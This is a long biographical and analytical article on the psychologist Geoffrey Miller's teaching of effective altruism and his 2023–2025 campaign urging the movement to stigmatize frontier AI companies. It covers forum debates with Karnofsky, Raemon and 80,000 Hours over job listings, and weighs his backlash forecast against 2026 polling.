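# Geoffrey Miller, effective altruism and its strategy on AI safety

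## A psychologist who taught effective altruism, 2018 to 2023

Geoffrey Miller is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico and a long-standing member of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Since 2023 he has argued that the movement is too close to the companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and that its members should stop working for them. By then he had been teaching a university course on EA for five years, and he has taught it again since.

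EA grew out of a few British organisations. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, was founded in 2009. 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011 and named for the number of working hours in a career, gives career advice and runs a widely used job board. EA's followers put money and careers into global health, animal welfare and reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. They argue about all of this on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, where most of the debate over Miller's views took place.

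Many in the movement count AI among the existential risks. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. They fear that someone will build either one before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making such a system reliably pursue what people intend. The most likely builders are the frontier labs, the companies with the most capable general AI systems. In the summer of 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* by 80,000 Hours listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders, with Mistral and xAI as contenders.

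### Money, jobs and people

EA's ties to these companies go back to at least 2017. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) presented the grant as the start of a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance there with one other director.

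Critics objected within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) reasoned that if $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from the deal, most obviously endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A defence appeared later in the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*. According to one account there, OpenAI's Sam Altman had offered the seat casually and would have managed without the grant, and Karnofsky used the seat to make the leadership spend time on safety. A commenter added that the grant had not brought OpenAI into existence. That may well be right, but it does not answer Hoffman, because if OpenAI could easily have done without the money, the endorsement becomes a larger part of what it received.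 Miller later said much the same about job advertisements.

The second tie is career advice. In June 2023 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at leading AI labs. The EA Forum version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, listed among the advantages reducing risks from AI, gaining skills and standing, and possibly shaping how a lab governs itself. It also warned that some roles could do substantial harm and that readers should probably avoid them. The organisation revised the review in May 2024 because events over the intervening year had made it more worried about such jobs. Koehler (2024) introduced the new version on the forum and summed up the overall view as "it's complicated". Readers of Miller's attacks on this advice can easily forget that it came with conditions from the start.

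Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025. Miller has said that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have "all hired EAs".

None of this shows whether EA influenced the labs or the labs influenced EA. Someone who thinks well of the labs' safety teams will see EA placing its people where they can influence decisions. Miller sees companies gaining a good reputation while giving up little in return, a view he held by early 2024. He wrote on the forum that EA's funders had been "way too naive" in thinking they could steer the industry away from catastrophe by backing the right sort of AI developer. He thought they had underestimated corporate incentives and individual hubris. In another comment, he added that EA organisations should try very hard to avoid entanglement with companies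 such as Anthropic, however well-intentioned they seem.

### From neural networks to moral virtues

Miller earned his doctorate at Stanford under the psychologist Roger Shepard, with a dissertation on the role of sexual selection in the evolution of the human brain. His first book, *The Mating Mind* (2000), presented that idea to a general audience. He joined the University of New Mexico in 2001 and has had tenure there since 2008.

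Some of his earliest papers were about AI. In 1989 he and two colleagues published a method for designing neural networks with genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate designs, tests them, breeds new ones from the best with some random changes, and repeats the process many times. The paper has 1,299 citations, more than any of his journal articles, according to Miller's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2025). He later simulated how learning might evolve. At the University of Sussex in the early 1990s, he worked on simulated robots that chased and fled from one another, and whose tactics evolved in response to their opponents'.

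This gives him more of a technical background than most psychologists who write about AI risk, but he stopped doing AI research in the late 1990s, long before current systems existed. His CV lists no refereed paper on AI safety. He has written about the subject in essays and comments, and had 39 posts and 705 comments on the EA Forum by August 2025. The University of New Mexico's page *Geoffrey Miller* nonetheless lists AI safety first among his research interests, ahead of sex research and evolutionary psychology.

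Miller seems to have come to EA through an interest in morality as a biological puzzle. His general theory is that many human traits, including humour, artistic talent and kindness, evolved partly as fitness indicators, which are reliable signals of a person's quality as a mate or ally because they are hard to fake. In a 2007 paper he extended the theory to moral virtues. In a 2019 essay he argued that civilisation would be impossible without virtue signalling, the display of one's good character to others, though the term is usually an insult. The idea is relevant to his later campaigning, since shaming an industry can only work if people care how their jobs look to others.

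In August 2016 Miller gave a talk on virtue signalling at EA Global, effective altruism's main conference series. In October 2017 he spoke on evolutionary psychology and existential risk from AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation in Berkeley. His course on effective altruism began a few months later.

### The course

Miller taught "The Psychology of Effective Altruism" in the spring terms of 2018, 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2025. He has given inconsistent figures for its size. His CV lists enrolments of 20, 25, 16, 9 and 8 for those terms. In a forum post written while he was preparing the 2023 version, he described a seminar of about 20 to 25 students. But when he published the new syllabus in *Updated 'Psychology of EA' course* (2023), he recalled only 8 to 12 a year for 2018 to 2020. The CV is probably more reliable, since it has a separate number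 for each term and roughly fits the earlier post. Based on the CV, enrolment fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2025.

Most of the students were psychology majors, with a graduate student or two each term. New Mexico is a large state university, and Miller described a student body that included military veterans, parents of young children, recent immigrants who spoke English as a second language, and many first-generation college students. Few had any background in moral philosophy, economics or computer science, so he focused the seminar on the psychology of the movement rather than the technical moral philosophy that other EA courses tended towards. He taught why EA's ideas appeal to people and why people find them hard to live by.

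One of the 2023 readings was a paper on the evolved psychological barriers to effective altruism. Another covered scope insensitivity, the failure of people's concern to grow with the number of victims. The list also included the psychologist Paul Bloom's case against empathy as a moral guide and a survey of moral psychology by Jonathan Haidt. For the classes on animal welfare, Miller assigned a video on the question of why vegans are so annoying. A session on charities and ethical shopping included a recorded interview with him about virtue signalling.

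When Miller overhauled the course, he changed its difficulty much more than its topics. In 2018 he assigned the textbook *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, along with many journal papers in philosophy and psychology. Miller later judged this too demanding for typical undergraduates at his university, and thought the book somewhat outdated. In 2023 he assigned no textbook. Students watched short videos and read mostly short web articles, each listed with its word count and expected reading time at 200 words a minute, and spent most of each weekly two-and-a-half-hour meeting in discussion.

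AI had a modest place in both versions. Miller listed AI safety among twelve main topics for 2018 to 2020, but he said he spent less time on the governance, economics and technical side of alignment. On the 2023 schedule, one of the fifteen classes was about AI risk and two were about animal sentience and welfare. The AI risk class had about 54 minutes of required reading, nearly all of it a long 80,000 Hours article on preventing an AI catastrophe. The rest was a short essay in which Miller asked which humans an aligned AI should be aligned with. Students also had 48 minutes of video and an optional exercise to try ChatGPT. A later class on robots and brain emulation touched on digital minds, and the careers class included automation.

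Some of these choices look odd beside what Miller wrote soon afterwards. One of the required AI videos was a four-minute OpenAI film about aligning its systems with human intent. He also required students to read an essay by Karnofsky for the class on digital minds. For the session on careers, in the spring of 2023, he assigned two articles from 80,000 Hours and recommended its free one-to-one advice calls. He would soon accuse the organisation of supplying the labs with talent.

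A reader named Jason suggested that Miller add more material critical of EA, at least as optional reading. Miller replied that earlier versions of the course had included more, but the critiques mostly rested on moral intuitions his students already had, so students raised the same objections in discussion without reading them. He thought very few of the critiques were better than what a typical undergraduate could produce. His reply is reasonable as a description of what happened in class, but it dismisses the literature rather too quickly. A psychology student will not independently come up with the argument in "Poverty Is No Pond", a 2011 essay by the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar on how hard it is to know what foreign aid does to the people who receive it.

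By early 2024 Miller was asking forum readers to suggest material for a new college course on "Psychology and AI". He was on sabbatical that year, and his CV lists no such course among those he taught through spring 2025. It does list the EA seminar, which he taught again that spring, well after he had come to oppose the movement's dealings with the labs.

### A member with complaints

Miller writes about the movement as "we". In one forum comment he advised "we EAs" on handling hostile critics. He said many are ideologues who will never change their minds, so EAs should argue with them to win over the onlookers. The advice is slightly at odds with his own position, since by then he had published an essay on a moral backlash against AI and was becoming a critic himself.

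He took the same position in March 2024, when Wenar published "The Deaths of Effective Altruism" in *Wired*. In the EA Forum thread *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), Miller called the article a deliberately misleading "hatchet job". He worried mainly about who would benefit from it. Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the "effective accelerationist" movement for faster AI progress, had greeted the article as a victory, and Miller feared that discrediting EA would undermine every attempt to slow AI.

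Miller named no particular error in that comment, but others in the thread discussed the article in detail. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Wenar attacked most directly, replied that most of his information was available on its own website and that parts of the article were misleading or inaccurate. Several commenters agreed that he had misrepresented EA, and the student who had posted the link came to think there was little reason to read the piece. But Wenar had also criticized MacAskill's claim that $3,000 given to a climate lobbying group would cut emissions by 3,000 tonnes a year, tracing it to interviews and rough guesses. A commenter who works on climate within EA said the movement deserved the roasting on this point. Another, who defended the research group behind the estimate, conceded that MacAskill should not have relied on it. A third found the article harsh but saw no bad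 faith in it. Some commenters thus supported Miller's charge that Wenar misled readers, but only Miller said he did so deliberately.

Miller's complaints about EA's culture concern politics and age. He calls himself a libertarian centrist with some traditionalist tendencies, and he cites the movement's own surveys as evidence that its members lean left. In a comment on a long forum essay about American polarisation, he said that the author had repeated Democratic talking points, and he urged EA to stay out of partisan disputes. He argued that such disputes are seldom neglected or tractable, which are two of the tests EAs use in choosing a problem. His comment also made fourteen charges of authoritarianism against the Democrats and the left, which probably weakened his appeal for neutrality.

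He made both complaints under a post about experienced professionals who fail to get jobs in the field. He wrote that young people in EA often assume older colleagues are closed-minded and hard to work with. He added that, in his experience, organisations that look for "value-alignment" in a candidate also look for left-wing politics, atheism and globalism, which have no logical connection to EA or AI safety. A commenter who had just turned 50 had a different experience of age in EA, and had found people receptive to anyone who was open to their ideas in return. The commenter agreed that EA leans left but thought AI safety groups did so less than other non-profits, and had slowly learned that the only dissenter in a room could still be welcome there.

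More people agree with Miller about age. In the forum thread *Are older people overlooked within EA?* one participant called the problem long-standing and objected that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences, explicitly gave low priority to people in mid or late career. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA* criticised organisations short of managers for still wanting only "experienced senior EA's". Miller had once rated the ageism as perhaps only mild to moderate, adding that at 57 he was probably biased. He also disputed the usual argument for favouring young recruits, which is that a recruit of 20 has fifty working years to offer and a recruit of 60 only ten. He wrote that the younger one may lose interest after a couple of years, whereas somebody who changes course late in a career, at some professional sacrifice, is more likely to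 stay.

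## The 2023 argument that EA should turn against the AI industry

Miller made his case against the AI companies in a comment on Holden Karnofsky's post *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023). Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board as part of Open Philanthropy's grant, advised the companies to do more alignment research, guard their models against theft and work towards common safety standards. He also wanted them to avoid hype and set up governance that would let them turn down profits when a system looked dangerous. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, held equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

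Karnofsky thought the world would be better off if it took longer to develop transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society fundamentally. He saw at least a 10% chance that such systems would arrive within ten years, which he found very scary. He asked companies to discuss in advance when they would stop training more powerful models. But he also wanted careful companies to succeed, which meant raising money, recruiting, and staying able to build the most advanced systems.

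Miller answered that a crucial strategy was missing. He argued that if AI threatened human survival, the companies should shut down their research and do something else, "maybe just for the next few centuries". He doubted that regulation or gentle coaxing could achieve this, given arms races and corporate incentives. He proposed new social norms that would attach a heavy moral stigma to AI research and to the people and companies doing it, and said EA should stop "playing nice" with the industry. He wrote that companies racing towards dangerous capabilities without credible safeguards were evil, and that people should call them evil and treat them accordingly until they stopped.

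Miller added that he did not understand why so many EAs encouraged AI development. The researcher Katja Grace collected several of their reasons in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Some thought that faster work makes progress smoother, or that safety research is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive. Others thought capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, teaches skills that alignment researchers need.

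Karnofsky gave a different reason in his reply. He said he would consider slowing or stopping AI if he saw a way to do it reliably and worldwide, but he did not think advising particular companies to close was a promising step toward that. He argued that partial progress would be worse than none if it slowed the relatively cautious companies and left the others alone.

Karnofsky's argument is a good answer to a request that individual companies shut down, but Miller had proposed stigmatizing the whole industry. The argument still has some force against that proposal, because a researcher with friends in EA will feel the movement's disapproval far more than one who has never heard of it, so companies that hire from EA would lose staff first. A commenter called Max unintentionally gave an example on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI whose readers overlap with EA's. Max defended Miller's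 idea by saying that many bright EAs would probably be doing capabilities work already if they did not think it wrong. If so, moral disapproval does keep talent away, and it keeps away the most conscientious people. But Karnofsky's argument works only if the cautious companies are careful enough to make up for what they add to the race, and Miller did not believe they were.

A forum reader named Miguel thought money would decide the matter. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and AI was attracting heavy investment. Miller replied that greed was strong but moral disgust could be stronger, and that AI research would suffer if investing in AI, working on it or voting for politicians who favoured it became taboo. Miguel still expected most people to side with the technology, because its defenders could promise to make life easier. Both views now have some support. Americans increasingly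 use chatbots but remain highly sceptical of what AI will do to society, according to Jeffrey Gottfried of the Pew Research Center, quoted in The Next Web (2026).

Another reader, who had heard Miller suggest a pause of centuries on a podcast, asked whether he thought it viable. Miller conceded that it might not be likely. He said he had mainly wanted to remind people that AI could be a major evolutionary transition, comparable to the origin of multicellular life or of human intelligence, and that such transitions normally take hundreds of thousands of years or more. This is a fair corrective to thinking in quarterly profits, but a weak reason for choosing centuries, since evolution's slowness was not a safety measure. Elsewhere Miller spoke of pausing AI for "a few decades".

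### The essay of May 2023

Miller had told Karnofsky's readers that he was working on a longer piece about stigma. On 31 May 2023 he published *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* on the EA Forum, where it received 148 points and 22 comments. He wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose approach to AI he criticised in the comments. Schukraft explained in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the funder wanted new considerations that might change its views on AI timing and risk. The contest received 135 entries, and Open Philanthropy divided $225,000 among six winning entries, which did not include Miller's.

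Miller chose the contest question on the probability that someone would develop AGI by 1 January 2043. He argued that most forecasters concentrate on how hard the technical problems are and assume that talent, money and hardware will keep growing. He thought public anger could cut off those resources. So he instead considered the likelihood of a backlash by 2043 strong enough to slow AGI, which he called "fairly high" without giving a figure.

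Miller expected the backlash to grow largely out of harms from narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. In his view, novels and films since *Frankenstein* had already prepared the public to fear AI, so events only had to connect that fear to real products. His first trigger was unemployment. Language models were advancing faster than robots, which suggested that lawyers, accountants and software engineers might lose their jobs before manual workers did. These professionals are educated and politically engaged, and losing their jobs would give them time to organise. He thought such job losses would provoke a backlash in 5 to 20 years.

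His second trigger was sex, including deepfake pornography, erotic chatbots that imitate a user's neighbours or former lovers, and sex robots. He predicted that people would come to see AI researchers as traders in digital slaves. His third trigger was violence. He worried less about engineers' mistakes than about terrorists, stalkers and hostile states that might hack cars or use drones to kill from a distance.

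Several readers doubted that these harms would discredit AI as a whole. One pointed out that, by the reasoning about sex, the internet and video games would also have been banned. Another thought the public would blame whoever made the sex robots or killer drones, and that respectable AI companies would join in the condemnation. This objection is weaker for unemployment. As two commenters noted, OpenAI has described its goal as building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so it could hardly dismiss job losses as misuse. One of the two, havequick, feared instead that people would react too late, when AI could already do everyone's job and a strike would no longer threaten anyone.

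Miller then described four chokepoints, resources that AI companies need and other people can withhold. The first was talent. The stigma he had in mind for AI work was like that of a sex offender or a mass murderer, with parents disowning their children, spouses filing for divorce and landlords refusing to rent. He argued that AI researchers were used to admiration and had no experience of living with contempt, and that they could easily move to well-paid work in computer games or cybersecurity.

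Miller argued that AI companies would lose funding because moral disgust spreads from a tainted activity to anything close to it. If the public came to despise OpenAI or DeepMind, investors might shun Microsoft and Google as well, until those companies got rid of the offending unit or their share prices collapsed. The disgust would spread to suppliers in the same way. Miller called this "ethical back-propagation", after the method of training neural networks by passing errors backwards through their layers. He pictured AI companies unable to find chips, cloud computing, banks, lawyers or even caterers.

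The last chokepoint was law, but Miller believed that stigma usually has to come first, because politicians seldom agree across party lines to restrict something the public does not already condemn. Governments found it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons once people had seen what mustard gas did in the First World War, and to ban human cloning once it had become a moral taboo in the 1990s. Conversely, the stigma against cannabis faded in the United States from the 1960s, and many states later legalised it. Stigma would also help with enforcement, since bad actors will find it harder to evade a law if their friends, relatives and colleagues think the work is evil and are willing to report them. A commenter suggested adding cash rewards for reporting. Miller concluded that global regulation of AI was probably impossible without global stigma.

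Miller wrote that he was taking no position on whether a backlash would be good or bad, but this is hard to take at face value because he had already urged EAs to start one in his comment to Karnofsky. When a LessWrong reader asked whether he was predicting a backlash or recommending it, he said he was predicting it and that later essays would probably recommend it. He published no such essay on the forum in the following two and a half years, though he openly recommended the strategy in a 2025 comment on LessWrong, a plea for the courage to condemn people who work on AGI. The difference matters because predicting a backlash required him to show only that it was likely and would slow AI, whereas recommending one also required him to show that it would hit the right companies and do more good than harm.

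### Historical comparisons

Chemical weapons and human cloning support Miller's claim that stigma prepares the way for law, but the world could give up both without losing much. A LessWrong commenter considered cloning the closest comparison but still inadequate, because its benefits were uncertain and its experiments hard to hide, whereas every part of the economy uses computing power and nobody can say exactly where "doing AI" begins. Chemical weapons also horrified people only after they had killed, while Miller's triggers are supposed to cause a smaller horror in time. Max, who was otherwise sympathetic, predicted that the triggers would not lead to well-aimed worldwide restrictions, because people would be angry about misuse of narrow AI and most of the danger lay elsewhere.

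On the EA Forum, a commenter suggested nuclear power as a technology that a backlash had slowed, but conceded that the world still has reactors and bombs and that few people shun nuclear scientists. The commenter also thought AI research was easier to do in private than nuclear work, which needs controlled materials. That is true of small experiments, but the largest AI systems need data centres, which neighbours can see and oppose much as they have opposed reactors. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, and even more oppose building them in their own communities, according to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Miller did not include building sites among his chokepoints, but they may be easier to block than the ones he listed.

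Miller preferred to compare AI with fields close to his own. He said that left-wing activists had radically slowed behaviour genetics, intelligence research, evolutionary psychology and the study of sex differences by deterring students, blocking government grants and keeping the work out of leading journals. He regretted this, but proposed using the same tactics against AI for better ends. If he is right about these fields, stigma can slow research without any law against it. A commenter replied that behaviour genetics is a niche subject with little money behind it, and that even there the stigma was far weaker than what Miller imagined for AI. Miller has a tenured career in evolutionary psychology, which suggests that the stigma in that field was also far weaker.

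The comparison also raises a problem that Miller did not address. He wrote that researchers in such fields have become self-selected for disagreeableness and emotional stability because they face so much hostility. If stigma did the same to AI, the people still building it would be those who cared least what others thought of them. Karnofsky had expressed a similar worry about companies.

In another exchange, a commenter named Micah argued that only a taboo as strong as the one on incest would seriously hinder AI. Micah cited pornography as proof that a weak stigma does little when there is money to be made. Miller, who had taught classes on human sexuality for 20 years and knew something about the industry, replied that a pornographic film takes a couple of performers, a small crew and a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas an AI developer might need tens of millions of dollars, skilled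 staff, cloud computing and a long lease. Activists, he said, could put pressure on each of these. Micah answered that Pornhub was a large software company, and that stigma would leave the decisions about AI to people who were happy to work in secret. Miller pointed out that Pornhub only distributes videos that other people produce.

Miller has the stronger argument about cost. But investors put up such large sums because they hope for enormous returns, which also give them a reason to ignore the stigma.

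Another commenter pointed out that cybercrime flourishes in many countries, sometimes with government support, even though it arguably carries more stigma than pornography and needs skilled people for its more complex operations. Miller called this a good example and predicted that AI-assisted crime would make AI less popular. He did not address the problem that stigma in one country does little to developers whom another country protects. When a LessWrong reader said that at least one nation would come to see AGI as essential to its security, Miller replied that the United States was the only significant developer and that its companies should stop driving the arms race. He had been more careful in the essay, where he tied the prospects for an international agreement to public concern in both the United States and China.

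### Violence and the right amount of stigma

A stigma strong enough to break up marriages might also get people killed. In the essay Miller rejected violence on practical grounds, because activists who use it lose their moral superiority. In the comments he said the backlash would need "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for a few decades but not so much that researchers or executives got hurt. The commenter havequick also wanted a peaceful movement but thought that controlling stigma so precisely was neither feasible nor desirable. In havequick's view, EAs were already so afraid of what some unstable person might do that they avoided decisive action, and whoever committed any violence would bear the guilt for it.

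On feasibility, havequick is surely right, since nobody can keep a mass movement's hatred at a chosen level. That is a reason to be careful about starting one. Miller shows little such care in his essay. Even if he was only predicting the effects of stigma, the possibilities he listed included physical danger to AI researchers, whom bodyguards and police might find too disgusting to protect.

Another reader, Peter, worried that the newly unemployed would blame the wrong people, and wanted EAs to be ready to tell them that AI companies were responsible. Miller agreed, and expected the companies to run disinformation campaigns blaming immigrants, outsourcing or anything else that would distract from automation.

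Miller made his remark about naive EA funders in the same thread. A commenter named Remmelt had written that core people in the community had inadvertently helped the labs get started. Miller agreed and called the funders' approach a "huge strategic blunder". In a different discussion, Karnofsky also denied that the grant had been crucial to OpenAI, but he accepted that the company's work posed big risks to the world and that its product releases had already added to hype and acceleration. His denial does little to answer Miller's criticism, which was of the plan to steer the company. If the money hardly mattered, any steering had to come from the board seat.

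### The forecast in 2026

Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so it can't be settled yet, but it has been fairly accurate on public opinion so far. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the survey that asked about data centres, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

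The trend is less helpful to Miller's argument. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said so rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year of Miller's essay. In June 2026 it was 52% again, even though AI had become much more capable. Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that worry among young adults kept rising. That exception matters for the talent chokepoint because AI companies will want to recruit young adults.

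Being more concerned than excited about AI is also much milder than refusing to rent a flat to someone who builds it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about the scientific advances it might bring. Miller later said that so much worry had produced so little stigma because most people are concerned but do not know they are in the majority, which they need to know before they can shame the minority. This explanation became less plausible after ABC, CBS and the Associated Press all publicised such majorities in the autumn of 2026.

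Money has kept flowing into the AI industry. *Invitation for bets*, an EA Forum post, offered bets against optimistic projections of Anthropic's revenue and linked to two economists who asked whether a valuation of $2 trillion was reasonable. Its argument is about whether the shares are worth the price and doesn't appeal to shame.

The evidence on talent is thinner. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has called EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". She thinks that people who train for safety research mostly end up at the frontier labs because the most attractive jobs are there. Elmore opposes the labs and was giving an impression, not a count of hires. But if she is even roughly right, the stigma Miller called for has not yet taken hold within EA, the movement he first asked to impose it.

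## The dispute over Sam Altman and jobs at AI companies, 2024 to 2025

In the spring of 2024, a series of scandals at OpenAI gave Miller an easier target than the whole AI industry. Several senior members of its Superalignment team, which was working out how to control superintelligent systems, resigned over a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. It had also made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it by threatening them with the loss of their shares.

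On 22 May, Miller (2024) compared OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sam Bankman-Fried in *A tale of two Sams*. Bankman-Fried was an EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed in November 2022, and he was by then in prison for fraud. Miller wrote that EAs had spent thousands of hours asking how they had failed to see through Bankman-Fried, and that they now faced the same test. He thought the evidence against Altman was at least as strong as the evidence against Bankman-Fried had been before FTX collapsed, with far more at stake for humanity. He asked whether EA should keep encouraging talented young people to join AI companies when many of them quit in frustration. In a note at the end, he admitted that he had written hastily and with emotion.

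A commenter named Scott thought Miller had drawn too broad a lesson from FTX. Scott described Altman as a cut-throat businessman with shady practices, rather like Bill Gates or Elon Musk, and said people can make deals with such men if they remember the risk of betrayal. Scott thought EAs could keep their distance from Altman, describe his good and bad qualities honestly, and support a better replacement if the chance arose. Scott called it a wild leap to conclude from Altman's conduct that every AI company was a bad actor and that alignment was impossible, and added that the politicians and activists Miller would need as allies instead could be just as ruthless.

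Miller agreed that moral stigmatization, which he called a "powerful but blunt instrument", loses nuance by dividing the world into bad actors and everyone else. He was willing to stigmatize the whole AI industry because he saw no other practical way to slow it. He also thought Altman had made himself so easy to stigmatize that EAs might as well take advantage. He did not weigh the effect on EAs' credibility. They ask the public to trust their judgement about unfamiliar risks, and earning that trust will be harder if they knowingly describe companies as more alike than they are.

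Another commenter, Neel, asked what Altman's behaviour had to do with Anthropic or Google DeepMind, given that Anthropic's founders had chosen to leave OpenAI. Miller replied that both companies were still pursuing AGI and were therefore no more ethical than OpenAI. He said he would respect Anthropic if it shut down its capabilities research for a decade. Miller's argument therefore hardly depends on Altman's character, since Miller would have opposed OpenAI under an honest chief executive too.

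Another commenter suggested a better use for the scandals. Critics could make OpenAI toxic to investors and business partners, which would give other labs a strong incentive to improve their own governance. This plan depends on critics treating better-behaved labs more favorably, which Miller refused to do.

Manuel, who also took Scott's side, thought EA already seemed to be at war with Altman. He feared that Altman and the rest of the industry might respond by cutting off everyone connected with EA who worked on AI safety, which would bring about the outcome EAs were trying to avoid. Miller said he didn't much care if the industry cut its ties with EA. He thought OpenAI was about as likely to pause at EA's polite request as a big meat company was to slow its chicken production until it found humane methods. Whether he was right not to care depends on what those ties achieve, and the most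 visible of them was the 80,000 Hours job board.

### The request to delist OpenAI

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (3 July 2024), Raemon argued that OpenAI had been too reckless and manipulative to deserve free recruitment from EA. Raemon cited its broken promise of computing power, its non-disparagement agreements, and reports that Altman had misled his own board. Raemon was more cautious than Miller, accepting that some people might still do good at OpenAI, but only with unusual skill and a clear plan for coping with its culture. Raemon argued that a public job board does not select for either. Raemon also leaned against advertising Anthropic's jobs but thought the case less clear.

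Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied the same day. Barnes had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first, but did not regard a listing as an endorsement. The board was meant to show people jobs where they could work on important problems or gain the experience to do so later, and some of those jobs were at organisations whose mission Barnes disagreed with. About a month earlier, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work.

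Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a fake safety job, using a current OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher as a test case. Raemon put the chance at 60% that it was really a capabilities job with some lip service to alignment. Barnes relied on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams and did not expect them to be outright lies, but said it would count against a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or adopted a less safety-focused goal. Raemon answered that a company that had broken its promise to its own safety team no longer deserved that kind of trust. Raemon was right about the trust, but Barnes had at least given criteria that an OpenAI team could fail to meet.

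Miller joined the discussion on 12 July and went much further. He argued that OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and "even Anthropic" were recklessly pursuing AGI, and that 80,000 Hours gave them EA's moral approval by advertising their jobs. He wanted EAs to denounce these companies and discourage people from working with them. Miller had already urged EAs, including 80,000 Hours, to publicly boycott OpenAI. His comment about the job board received 6 points, while Raemon's post received 257. Some of the difference is probably because he commented nine days after the post, but the thread as a whole was much more hostile to OpenAI than to the industry.

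The debate changed what job seekers saw. Before it, the note beside OpenAI's jobs called the company a leader in AI research and said of its safety work only that it was in the news. By 5 July, 80,000 Hours had added that it recommended specific positions and not necessarily others. By 8 August, it had replaced "recommend" with "post", mentioned concerns about OpenAI's treatment of staff, and warned on the listings of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that working there could do harm. Raemon called this an improvement. 80,000 Hours kept all three companies on its job board.

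A longer-standing critic, Remmelt, objected that Barnes's account left out the job board's earlier policy. In May 2023 Remmelt had written to 80,000 Hours about listings that included a software engineer to build and deploy OpenAI's products and a technical product manager at Anthropic. The organisation removed one. As late as February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that a job at a lab could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs.

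### The turn to AGI and the missing examples

80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on "helping the transition to AGI go well", because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. Many commenters under *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) regretted that other causes would get less attention. Miller welcomed the attention to AI risk but called the new goal "catastrophically naive". He wrote that it assumed researchers could solve alignment, governments could agree on and enforce safety treaties in time, and today's children could flourish in a world with AGI. He said he had seen no principled argument for any of these assumptions.

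He also said that 80,000 Hours had done "a lot of harm" by encouraging young EAs to join AI companies and improve them from within. He argued that the companies had talked about risk but kept racing, and that if the only way to survive was to stop the push towards AGI, 80,000 Hours should say so.

Arden Koehler, who leads the organisation's web programme, agreed the next day that a pause would probably help if everyone observed it, and thought working out how to achieve one fell within the new focus. She was less pessimistic than Miller about alignment and did not think treaties were strictly necessary, but she was more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to give up such a lucrative technology. They disagreed about whether solving alignment or persuading the world was more likely, though both considered each unlikely, and neither offered much evidence.

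Miller raised the job board again in another 2025 thread, about AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' video channel. He praised the video under discussion, then asked why the organisation still advertised dozens of jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said the jobs included capabilities development, lobbying and propaganda, and that even the safety jobs seemed to exist for public relations. Barnes replied that the policy was not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies, and asked which ones Miller meant.

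Miller named none. He answered that Barnes was making judgement calls about harm that assumed alignment was possible. Miller's accusation would have been fair in early 2024, as Remmelt's examples show, but he did not support it in 2025. His point about lobbying was better supported. 80,000 Hours openly recommends some advocacy roles at frontier companies, while acknowledging in a footnote that such work involves companies shaping the rules for themselves and their competitors.

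### Influence, legitimacy and stigma

In his comments from these years, Miller argued that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at AI labs and warn people away from them. He gave four reasons. EAs had tried for a decade to influence the labs from the inside and had failed. Their presence made the labs look responsible. Advertising the jobs undercut the stigma that could slow the industry, since EAs could not shame people for taking jobs that EA recommended. Finally, aligning ASI might be impossible, in which case safety work at companies trying to build it was only safety-washing.

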